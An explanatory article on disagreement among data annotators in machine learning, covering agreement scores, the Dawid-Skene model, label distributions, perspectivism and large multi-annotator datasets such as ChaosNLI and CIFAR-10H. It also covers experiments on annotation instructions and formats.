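# Label distributions, explanations and multi-perspective annotation as alternatives to a single correct label

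## What a single label discards and what can be kept instead

Many machine-learning systems learn from examples that people, called annotators, have judged. An example, or item, may be a pair of sentences, a photograph, an online comment or a chatbot's reply. Annotators often give different answers for the same item, and the usual practice is to reduce those answers to a single label. Developers use that label to train a model and then as the correct answer when testing it. Since the 2010s, a growing number of researchers, many of them in natural language processing (the part of computer science that deals with human language), have argued for also keeping a record of how many annotators gave each answer, who gave which, why, and how sure they were.

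### From guidelines to one label

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends roughly the following sequence for a labelling project. The managers start with a question and a list of permitted answers. They write guidelines on when to use each answer, test them on a small sample, and rewrite the parts that caused difficulty. Annotators then label the items in batches. After each batch, the managers measure how far the annotators agree. If agreement is too low, they retrain the annotators, revise the guidelines or send the batch back. Once it is high enough, someone resolves the remaining conflicts.

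The agreement check usually corrects for chance, since even two people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, a common score for two annotators, is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. When one answer dominates, kappa can be low even if agreement is high. If both annotators give the more common answer to 95 per cent of items, they would agree on 90.5 per cent by chance, so actual agreement of 90 per cent gives a score slightly below zero. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), use this arithmetic to argue that good labels do not require a high score. A high score does not guarantee good labels either, because two annotators can make the same mistake.

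Annotation projects often check agreement on only a sample and have one annotator label everything else. Aroyo and Welty (2015) report in *Truth Is a Lie* that often more than 90 per cent of examples are seen by only one person. Those examples have no recorded disagreement to discard.

When annotators' judgements conflict, the standard way to settle on a label is a majority vote. Klie and his co-authors reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or checking. Among the datasets whose makers settled conflicts, most used a vote and only three reported using a statistical model.

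The best-known such model comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate, without knowing the true answers, how often the people who compile patient records make errors. Their model assumes that each item has one true answer, which nobody observes, and gives each annotator a table of the probability of each possible response given each possible true answer. The fitting procedure estimates the true answers from the current tables, re-estimates the tables from those answers, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

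An example from Passonneau and Carpenter shows how the result can overrule a vote. There are two categories, and 80 per cent of items belong to category 2. Two annotators answer 1 and a third answers 2. For each category the model multiplies its overall frequency by the probability that each annotator would respond as they did:

- if the truth is 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- if the truth is 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

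Dividing both figures by their sum gives category 1 a probability of 0.11 and category 2 a probability of 0.89. The outvoted annotator's label is more probable, partly because category 2 is so common and partly because the first two annotators often answer 1 when the true category is 2.

The 0.89 expresses confidence about a single hidden answer, not the share of annotators who chose category 2, which was only one in three. With more annotators, it will usually move towards 0 or 1 even if people stay divided. In the survey *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) likewise observe that models of this kind attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators and leave no room for ambiguous items. That trade-off is sensible for a question such as whether a photograph contains a bird, because the model can discount an annotator who clicks at random, which a simple vote cannot do.

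### One reply, four ratings

Sarcasm is a harder case. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, asked people online to type replies to an imaginary acquaintance called Steve. Other people then rated each reply on a six-point scale from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6 (completely sarcastic). Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, used these data in a competition for systems that learn from disagreement. They include an item in which you walk into a room, Steve says "hi!", and the reply is "hi". Annotators A812 to A815 rated the reply 1, 3 ("not so much"), 1 and 2 ("mostly not").

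The table lists several ways to store those ratings. For each one, the last column gives a different set of ratings that would produce the same record.

| Record | The "hi" reply | Other ratings with the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no label | not sarcastic | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Majority label | 1 | 1, 1, 5, 6 |
| Average | 1.75 | 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Label distribution | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 2, 3 from four other people |
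| Individual judgements | A812: 1, A813: 3, A814: 1, A815: 2 | none |

The yes/no row uses the cutoff from Jang and Frassinelli's own experiments. They counted ratings of 4, 5 and 6 as sarcastic and anything lower as not sarcastic, so that they could compare their data with older datasets that had only two labels. All four ratings of "hi" fall on the same side of that cutoff, so a contested item (one on which annotators gave different answers) becomes unanimous.

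The majority label is 1, "not at all", because two of the four people chose it. It would still be 1 if the other two had found the reply extremely sarcastic. The average uses every rating, but it treats the steps of the scale as equal in size and can be far from any rating given. For another item in the competition, four annotators rated, from −5 to 5, how far "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" mean the same thing. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average is 1.25, a weak yes that none of them gave, and there is no majority label because no answer occurs twice.

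A label distribution gives the share of annotators who chose each answer. For "hi", it shows that the annotators differed only mildly, since all of them stayed in the lower half of the scale and half chose the lowest point. It doesn't record how many annotators there were or who they were. Four hundred annotators who split the same way would produce the same six numbers, but their split would be far better evidence of what people in general think. With only four annotators, one person changing their answer moves a quarter of the distribution.

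Individual judgements keep the identifiers, so a researcher can look up what else A813 rated. The 3 here may reflect a habit of giving every plain reply a 3, or A813 may almost never go above 1 and have noticed something about this "hi". A researcher can calculate the other rows of the table from this one, but can't recover this row from the others.

It would be hard to recover a single correct label for each reply in this dataset with Dawid and Skene's model. With six possible answers, each annotator's table has thirty free entries, but each annotator rated only 32 or 40 replies. Xu and Jurgens note that such models perform poorly when judgements are this sparse. It is also unclear what the hidden truth would be. The obvious candidate is what the writer meant, and Jang and Frassinelli did ask the writers to rate their own replies. Of about 7,000 replies, 2,210 counted as sarcastic by the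 writers' ratings and 2,398 by the observers'. What a writer intended is a separate question from how the reply comes across, and a dataset can record answers to both.

### What else a record can hold

Numbers alone don't show why A813 chose 3. In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) asks dataset makers to release individual judgements, even if only for a small part of the data, along with whatever else they can responsibly publish about how each judgement was made. In one of Plank's projects, annotators could flag items they were unsure about, and they wrote free-text reasons for their choices. Annotators can also express uncertainty by giving a confidence score, ranking the possible answers, or choosing more than one.

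Practice is still uneven across the four competition datasets. All of them give annotators' age and gender. Two also give nationality, education and a written explanation for each judgement, but each of those two covers only 500 items and used the same four annotators throughout. A dataset of ironic posts in nine languages has 506 annotators and records their ethnicity and employment status, but not their reasons. For "hi", the only information about the annotators is their age and gender. A sentence of explanation from A813 might have settled whether they chose 3 because the bare reply sounded like mockery of Steve's exclamation mark or because 3 felt like a safe answer.

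### Where disagreement comes from

Xu and Jurgens sort the causes of disagreement into three categories, which are the data, the task and the annotators. They include error with the annotators, but it should be a separate category because it is the only cause that nobody wants a model to learn.

Some items are ambiguous. Aroyo and Welty asked crowds of annotators which medical relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. Annotators split between "treats" and "prevents" for a sentence about using DDT against typhus-carrying insects while antibiotics were scarce. The split fairly reflects the second sentence, which suggests a link between antibiotics and typhus without stating one.

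In other cases, the question itself causes the disagreement. The same study offered "cause" and "side effect" as separate answers, but annotators, including experts, could not tell which one a sentence expressed. Project managers can always remove such disagreement by imposing a rule, but this can make the labels worse. For example, one set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so they had to label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital as placing her in the capital.

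Annotators also bring different knowledge and values. One sentence mentioned haemophilia and the joint disease it causes without stating the causal link. Medical experts marked a causal relation because they knew it existed, while lay annotators read the sentence literally and marked none. Either reading can be the useful one, depending on what the data are for.

Then there are slips: a misread instruction, a wrong click, a rushed guess from someone who earns money by the item.

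Disagreement from the first three causes may carry information because it should recur with new annotators. A new group should split again over the DDT sentence, and other doctors should lean the same way on haemophilia. A model can learn such a pattern, but it cannot learn anything about the next item from a stray click. An unclear question is a partial exception because the disagreement reveals something about the question, which may need rewriting. Recurrence is also an imperfect test, since an annotator who has misunderstood the instructions will be wrong in the same way every time. For this reason, some researchers define an error as a label given for an invalid reason.

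Label counts alone cannot separate mistakes from reasonable disagreement. In one well-known item, the first sentence is "Technological advances generally come in waves that crest and eventually subside", and the second says that advances in electronics come in waves. Of 100 annotators, 82 said the second sentence follows from the first, 17 said it was undetermined, and one said it contradicted the first. The 17 have a reasonable argument, because what is true of technology in general need not be true of electronics. The one who chose contradiction may have made a mistake, or may have had a reason nobody else thought of. Written explanations help with such cases but don't fully settle them.

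### The positions in the dispute

Aroyo and Welty's essay frames the argument by listing seven "myths" of annotation, among them that every item has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, and that experts do better than lay people. In place of a single label, they store a count of votes for each possible answer. A sentence with all thirteen votes for one relation is clear, while one with twelve votes scattered over five options is unclear and should count for less in training and testing. They still screen out poor workers, by looking for people who regularly disagree with the crowd and seldom agree with anyone else in it. Before screening, they set aside the least clear sentences so that workers aren't penalized for an unlucky batch. They report that the screening is more than 90 per cent effective.

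Most later work uses Plank's term "human label variation", which refers to disagreement in which more than one answer is legitimate. Plank chose "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be valid. The term excludes errors, such as lapses of attention. Applying it requires someone to decide which answers are legitimate, and Plank lists separating errors from legitimate variation among the unsolved problems.

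*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) distinguishes two versions of perspectivism, the programme built on this observation. Weak perspectivism gathers many judgements per item but may still reduce them to one label, for instance by a weighted vote. Strong perspectivism keeps them all through training and testing. A weak perspectivist could therefore label "hi" as 1 after collecting four judgements, while a strong one would also keep the 2 and the 3. The simplest strong method, which needs no new software, is to enter the item in the training data once for every judgement, so "hi" appears twice with a 1, once with a 2 and once with a 3.

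They extend the case beyond matters of taste, citing a study in which thirteen specialists diagnosed 427 radiological images and no radiologist agreed with the majority on more than 89 per cent of them. A majority label therefore represents the people behind it imperfectly, though the dissenters were not necessarily right. Because a patient either has the lesion or does not, in medicine the finding is a stronger reason to ask more doctors than to treat every answer as valid.

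The most far-reaching claim is a recent one by Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), whose position paper *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* has a conference version of July 2026. They say researchers first treated variation between annotators as noise and then as a signal that could improve models. They call for a third stage, in which variation is a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values. Their main concern is preference comparisons, in which annotators judge which chatbot reply is better and developers use the judgements to train chatbots. In one example, two annotators compared answers to a request for five blue cocktails. One preferred the reply that went straight to the recipes, the other preferred the reply with a friendly introduction, and neither made a mistake. They do not count ties as variation, because annotators who all find two replies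 equally good share the same indifference. Where a system must settle on one output, they suggest the example of a court, which issues a single binding ruling and puts the dissenting opinions on file.

Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, objects to perspectivism on two grounds. The first is that perspectivists confuse sincerity with truth. An annotator's honest reaction is a fact about the annotator, so collecting such reactions describes the annotators rather than the text. The second is that annotation is repetitive, solitary and badly paid, and keeping every judgement does not change that. Apparent differences of perspective may also come from fatigue caused by the work. Valette would rather have skilled people build and analyse well-documented collections of texts, using coarser labels that take more thought.

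Valette offers no measurements, but there is some evidence for the worry about working conditions. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a combative review of 346 papers, describes annotators who suppress their own view and guess what the client wants, because unusual answers can cost them their pay. Poor conditions may therefore create false agreement as well as false disagreement, and keeping every judgement corrects neither. The objection about sincerity is strongest where there is a fact independent of anyone's reaction, as with a diagnosis. It is weaker for a question like how sarcastic a reply sounds, which is largely about people's reactions.

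The practical claims for preserving variation can be tested, but no training experiment can refute the view that variation deserves preserving for its own sake. One practical question is whether a model trained on fuller records comes closer to the answers of a varied group of people than one trained on majority labels. "Closer" can mean matching the distribution of answers or predicting what a particular annotator, such as A813, would say, and a model could do well at the first while failing at the second. Another question is whether the variation the model learns would reappear if other people judged the same items.

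## Studies that ask many people the same question

Datasets with several judgements per item usually have only three to five. A three-to-two vote is hard to interpret, because opinion may be evenly divided or two people may have made mistakes. More votes should help distinguish these cases. If the dissent comes from mistakes, one answer will take a clear lead as votes accumulate, but if people read the item differently, the split will persist. In 2019 and 2020, three research teams published collections with 50 to 100 judgements per item.

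### How the teams collected the judgements

Two of the teams worked on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An annotator assumes the first sentence is true and labels the second "entailment" if it must then be true, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. The pair about technological advances and electronics is an example. Many items come from SNLI, a dataset whose makers showed people the caption of a photograph. Those people then wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false (*SHALA-LLM*, 2026).

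Researchers have long disagreed about how strictly to define entailment. In formal logic, one sentence entails another only if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. Language technology researchers usually use a looser definition, in which one sentence entails another if a typical reader of the first would infer that the second is most likely true.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets and showed each pair to 50 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true", or ticked a box if a sentence made no sense. The researchers gave them little instruction because they wanted to capture everyday inferences. Of 509 workers, the researchers removed 14 whose answers correlated unusually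 poorly with other people's and 37 who had given fewer than 15 usable judgements. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each. Some people use the whole slider and others stay near the middle, so the researchers rescaled each person's answers within a batch to the same average and spread.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, kept the three fixed answers and collected 100 judgements per item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts. They picked pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had given the majority label. They also included 1,532 items from the αNLI dataset, without selecting for disagreement. For each αNLI item, annotators read the beginning and end of a short story and choose which of two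 sentences better explains what happened in between.

Screening annotators by their agreement on these items would have removed the disagreement the researchers wanted to measure, so they used a separate set of easy items, on each of which more than 95 per cent of 50 earlier annotators had agreed. Newcomers had to get five of these right, then pass a practice round in which the system corrected their mistakes. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden test, and the system blocked anyone whose accuracy fell below 75 per cent or who made four mistakes in a row. For the sentence pairs, 40 per cent of applicants failed the entry test. Those who were accepted worked quickly, with a median time of 10 to 13 seconds per item.

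The third collection, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements of 10,000 photographs from a standard test set for image recognition, or about 51 per photograph. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected them partly to train classifiers (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019). Annotators clicked one of ten labels arranged around the picture, such as "cat", "truck" or "ship". Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths describe the procedure more fully in *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (2020). Each person had to score at least 75 per cent in three practice blocks, then labelled 200 photographs, with an obvious one after every 20 as an attention check. The researchers excluded the 14 people who scored below 75 per cent on those checks.

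The photographs in CIFAR-10H are only 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged for display. The team chose them partly for their low resolution, because people make so few errors on sharp pictures of distinct objects that 50 judgements would show little variation. Much of the disagreement in the dataset therefore comes from missing visual detail.

ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H are still in use. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used ChaosNLI to test language models, and *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) used CIFAR-10H to test image classifiers.

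### What happens as votes accumulate

One SNLI item pairs a caption about a woman in headphones sitting on a bench with the sentence "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the dataset recorded entailment as the correct answer. Of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators, 93 chose neutral and seven chose entailment. Music is a reasonable guess, but she might be listening to a podcast or to nothing.

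If only 7 per cent of people favour entailment, a random group of five will give it a majority about three times in a thousand. This is rare, but SNLI's development set, which includes this item, has about 10,000 items, and Nie and his co-authors selected those with narrow votes. The ChaosNLI annotators had also just received training that the original five had not, which may explain some of the change.

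Disagreement on that item faded, and the old label turned out to be the minority view. On another item, more opinions made the division clearer. Annotators judged whether a caption describing a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached implies that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Three of the first five annotators said it did and two were neutral, while the hundred new opinions split 50 to 50.

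ChaosNLI re-examined only pairs whose labels were already doubtful. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25 per cent of the SNLI pairs and 32 per cent of the MNLI pairs. The changed labels make up 3.8 and 5.1 per cent of the full development sets, but some of the labels that were not re-examined might have changed too.

To check whether the new vote shares would hold up, Nie and colleagues recruited a second group of annotators who had not taken part in the main collection. They gave another 100 judgements per item on 200 randomly chosen items from each of the three parts. Their most common answer matched the first group's on 94 per cent of the SNLI pairs, 86 per cent of the MNLI pairs and 97 per cent of the story items. It matched the original five-person label on only 77.5 per cent of the SNLI pairs and 66 per cent of the MNLI pairs. The two groups' vote shares were also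 similar. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, they were 0.06 apart on SNLI, roughly the distance expected between two random samples of 100 from the same population. Equal shares for all three answers would have been 0.38 away from the first group's distribution.

A slider has no fixed answers to count, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski looked at the shape of the responses. They reasoned that if everyone has the same answer in mind and differs only through noise, the slider positions should form one bell curve around that answer. A difficult pair might widen the curve, but it would still have one peak. For each pair, they set aside ten judgements at random and fitted two models to the rest, one a single bell curve and the other a mixture of as many curves as seemed to suit the data. They then calculated how probable each model made the ten judgements they had set aside. A second peak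 that only reflected quirks of the judgements used for fitting would have made those ten less probable.

For most pairs, the single curve and the mixture did about equally well, which suggests that people shared one answer. Where they differed, the mixture nearly always did better. In 20 per cent of pairs, a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the judgements, while a substantial third curve was rare. People split, for instance, over whether swatting something has to be forceful. The 20 per cent figure may somewhat overstate how often opinions were divided, because two bell curves can also fit better than one when answers pile up at one end of the slider and tail off towards the middle. ChaosNLI's fixed answers avoid this problem, but they record a person who is 60 per cent sure in the same way as one who is certain.

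Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree because isolated sentences lack context, which each reader fills in differently. They showed annotators 300 pairs of related words, either alone, in sentences or with a full paragraph of context. Answers varied more as the amount of text grew, with a variance of 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Annotators largely agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking", but after they read a passage about boating on a particular canal, one group moved to contradiction while a smaller one stayed neutral. Longer texts also tire annotators, which makes their answers more scattered. However, random scatter should not create separate peaks, and the mixture model's advantage roughly doubled between words and sentences, though it did not grow further with paragraphs. The experiment is exploratory, but it does not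 support the idea that more context would settle most disputes.

### How disagreement is spread across items

ChaosNLI's sentence pairs were picked for disagreement, so they are weak evidence of how common it is. The story items, which were not selected this way, are better evidence. Most of them either drew near-unanimous answers or divided people sharply. In one divisive item, Uncle Jock becomes rich and is poor again a year later. Asked which sentence explained this better, 48 annotators chose the one about extravagant spending and 52 chose the one about poorly managed finances. Both are good explanations, and extravagant spending may be an example of managing finances poorly.

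Disagreement in CIFAR-10H is even more concentrated. On average, 95 per cent of a photograph's annotators chose the dataset's official label. Researchers often measure the spread of answers by entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and rises as answers diverge. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) counted 886 of the 10,000 photographs with an entropy of 0.25 or more. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes this level of agreement as unrealistically high for typical annotation work, because the pictures are easy and few projects can afford 50 annotators for each.

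CIFAR-10H annotators most often confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and cars with trucks. The team shuffled the positions of the labels between annotators so that misclicks would not repeatedly produce the same confusion. Battleday and colleagues take the confusions as a sign of which categories people find similar.

A unanimous vote among five people doesn't guarantee that everyone would agree. In a pilot study for ChaosNLI, 50 new annotators judged each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy of their answers was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI pairs chosen because the original vote was close. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) used 12 previously unanimous MNLI items as quality checks, but found that new answers to such items also varied.

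### Asking the same person again

The inference study with the 12 check items also let annotators choose more than one answer. They chose only one in 83 per cent of responses, which the researchers took as evidence that most variation is between people who are each fairly clear about their answer. But someone who is clear about an answer can still give a different one a month later.

When 70 per cent of annotators choose entailment for an item and 30 per cent choose neutral, seven people in ten might always choose entailment and the other three always neutral. The same split could also arise if each person chose entailment seven times out of ten. A second crowd would split 70 to 30 in either case, so the replication in ChaosNLI cannot distinguish between them. Asking the same people again would. People with fixed opinions would all repeat their answers, while people who waver would match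 their own earlier answer only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), which is also how often they would match another person's.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on four language tasks. For each task, they asked people to judge 50 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, then to judge them again two weeks later, when they would be less likely to answer from memory. Thirty people in the United States began the study and 16 completed both rounds. The table shows how often two people agreed with each other and how often one person gave the same answer twice. The last column, a rough calculation from those averages, is the gap between the two rates divided by the gap between the first rate and 100 per cent. It would be 0 if all the disagreement came from people changing their answers, and 100 per cent if nobody changed their answers.

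| Question | Two people agree | Same person repeats answer | Disagreement due to stable differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the second sentence follow? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Does the expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| All four tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

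On these figures, stable differences between people account for about a third of the disagreement over inference and less than a quarter overall. The sample is too small to rank the tasks reliably. Careless clicking would also make opinions look less stable than they are, while remembered answers would make them look more stable. Still, the figures suggest that much of a reproducible split can come from individual annotators wavering between answers. The 50–50 vote on the parachute may reflect two camps, or a hundred people who could each have chosen either answer. The difference doesn't matter for a model that predicts the label distribution, but wavering limits how well a model can predict a particular annotator's answer, because the annotator might not give the same answer again.

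Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two rates to sort individual items. They expected an item to be subjective if people disagreed with each other but repeated their own answers, and ambiguous or difficult if people also failed to repeat their own answers reliably. To check this, two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They had trouble agreeing (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47), and their final labels were not significantly related to the two rates. The rates are informative about a set of items, but nobody has shown that they can classify a single item.

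Studies rarely ask the same person to judge the same item twice. The same team searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-technology research and found 56 that reported doing so, over half of them on machine translation. Where the timing was known, the repeat usually came in the same session, when people may still remember their first answer. In one of the few studies of timing, in which people matched words between translations, consistency fell steadily as the gap grew from a week to a month.

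People can change their answers without being careless. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the plot. The expert did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segments began in much the same places each time (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels agreed far less (0.17 to 0.29). The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the changes. In two of the myths, the expert often applied the same label one step earlier or later than before. The study covers only one reader, but it shows that someone can be consistent about where an event begins and still be unsure what to call it.

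### What a vote count leaves open

An answer can be wrong even when a majority or a reproducible minority of annotators gives it. CIFAR-10H contains at least one photograph to which no annotator gave the official label. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) shows a picture labelled "deer" on which the votes were scattered and did not recover that label. More votes on the same blurred picture would not identify what was photographed.

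When annotators split 60–40 over a sentence, the cause could be an ambiguous item, a genuine difference of opinion or a shared misunderstanding of the instructions. Unlike with a photograph, there is often no object to check the labels against. *VariErr NLI* (2024), in which annotators reviewed the reasons behind their own and each other's labels, found that apparent variation often conceals errors. Screening annotators doesn't remove this difficulty. The ChaosNLI screening tests show that annotators could handle easy items, but not whether a particular minority answer on a hard item is sound.

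A vote count also doesn't show who is in the minority. All three collections used Mechanical Turk, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski admitted only people in five English-speaking countries, so splits that recur there might look different elsewhere. One ChaosNLI item describes men who go for a drink after work and find a tall blonde with "a fabulous face and figure" at the bar. The second sentence says that the men didn't appreciate her figure. Fifty-six annotators called this a contradiction and 44 called it neutral. Men and women may have read the passage differently, or older and younger people may have, but the totals don't show whether gender or age made a difference.

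## Experiments on how the question is put to annotators

A hundred votes on an item show how people answer one question in one format. ChaosNLI's annotators chose from three answers, while Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's moved a slider. The two studies also used different annotators and mostly different items, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the format. Other researchers have kept the items fixed, randomly assigned annotators different instructions or screens, and compared the answers.

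### Apply a rule or give an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of instruction in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Prescriptive guidelines tell annotators to apply a stated rule even if they disagree with it, while descriptive guidelines ask for their own view. To compare the two, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

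The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Because the guidelines also gave the prescriptive group far more to read, a control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
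|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Rule with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Rule with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the chance correction to more than two annotators. The two figures in the first row imply that chance alone would have produced about 67 per cent agreement, which is only about 7 points below the observed 74 per cent.

Asking about "criteria" made little difference without the detailed guidelines. Annotators given the short definition disagreed as much as those asked for their opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Those given the definition had probably fallen back on their own views.

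A social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels. Disagreement then means that an annotator has misapplied the policy or that the policy is unclear, and managers can act on either. The policy is also written down, so outsiders can dispute it. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive labels from enough members of the relevant population, and shouldn't treat low agreement as a sign of bad work. Röttger and his co-authors argue that most datasets follow neither approach, so their labels provide neither a consistent rule nor a usable survey of opinion. A rule can also be bad even if every annotator follows it, as with the instruction to assume that geographic relations never change.

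### Asking each person for a distribution

In a descriptive task, an annotator may be torn between two answers, and a single choice hides that uncertainty. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller asked people to judge photographs used in CIFAR-10H. Each person gave the most likely label and its probability, could add a second label with a probability, and ticked any labels that were definitely wrong.

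Suppose an annotator gives truck 70 per cent and automobile 20 per cent, and rules out all six animals. That leaves 10 per cent unassigned. One method spreads it evenly over the eight other labels, so even the animals get 1.25 per cent each. The other splits it between the two labels not ruled out, airplane and ship, which get 5 per cent each. If an annotator puts the full 100 per cent on one or two labels without ruling out all the others, the second method still reserves a small share for the labels not ruled out. The researchers rescale each annotator's numbers to add up to 100 per cent and then average them across annotators.

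Averaging annotators' probabilities can give a very different result from a vote. If everyone is 51 per cent sure that a picture shows a cat and 49 per cent sure that it shows a dog, a vote produces a unanimous "cat", while the averaged label is split 51 to 49. The average would be the same if 51 people were certain of the cat and 49 were certain of the dog. Researchers can tell doubt from disagreement only if the dataset includes each person's answer.

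The researchers collected 6,200 such answers for 1,000 photographs, mostly the contested ones. They used about six annotators per photograph, compared with 51 for CIFAR-10H, and obtained labels that were often similar to CIFAR-10H's. The correlation between the entropies of the two sets of labels was 0.60, and models trained on each set performed about equally well.

Collecting detailed answers required fewer people but more time in total. The median answer took 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single click in CIFAR-10H. Six answers therefore took about 192 seconds per photograph, and 51 clicks about 92, not counting the practice rounds for CIFAR-10H's annotators. The researchers estimate that six people giving only the most likely label and its probability would need 77 seconds. The method is most attractive where annotators are scarce, as with medical specialists. It would be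 unwieldy with hundreds of possible labels, and people may mean different things by "50 per cent".

### Several answers, confidence scores and scales

A simpler option is to let people choose every answer they find reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, model what happens when they may choose only one. For a yes/no question, leaving careless errors aside:

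share answering yes = share who accept only yes + (share who accept both × probability that they pick yes)

In an invented example, 30 per cent of annotators accept only "yes" when asked whether a comment is toxic, 20 per cent accept only "no", and 50 per cent find both answers defensible. If people in the last group pick "yes" nine times in ten, the vote is 75 per cent yes. If they reserve "yes" for clear cases and pick it two times in ten, the vote is 40 per cent yes. The majority label changes although nobody has changed their view of the comment, and the votes alone don't show how the last group chose between the two answers.

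This matters when developers choose a language model to replace annotators, since people and models may break ties differently. The paper's final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Models selected using single-choice ratings performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected with the help of multiple-choice ratings. The problem may be rarer in some tasks, such as the one in the inference study with 12 check items, where annotators seldom chose more than one answer.

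Other designs still ask for a single answer but also measure the annotator's doubt. Annotators in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) chose a label, explained it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. For one item, they judged whether "There is a little girl running on the beach" implies that the girl is two years old. An annotator can be entirely confident that the answer is "neutral", because the sentence doesn't give the girl's age. A low confidence score would point to a problem with the question.

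Scales record degrees of belief more directly. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 328 people used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge how likely one sentence made another. The researchers displayed a guide to the meaning of different parts of the scale, which should reduce differences in how people use it, though it also steers their answers. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied the scale itself with tighter controls. People rated the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 in sessions about a week apart, with a new random order each time and the rest of the task unchanged. Human and language-model ratings were most closely aligned on the 0–5 scale.

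### Asking people to predict others' answers

Annotators can also report what they expect other people to think. Collins, Bhatt and Weller asked their annotators to consider how 100 other workers might respond, which can produce more representative answers. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) had annotators in the United States read YouTube comments on cable news videos. The annotators said how offensive they found each comment and, separately, how offensive supporters of other political camps would find it. The researchers call the second judgement vicarious offence.

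In a pilot on 270 comments, 66 per cent of the annotators were Democrats, 23 per cent Republicans and 11 per cent independents. For the main study, the team reserved at least six of the 20 places per comment for each group and repeated the pilot batches under the same rule. The final dataset has 2,310 comments, including 600 that mention abortion and 600 that mention guns.

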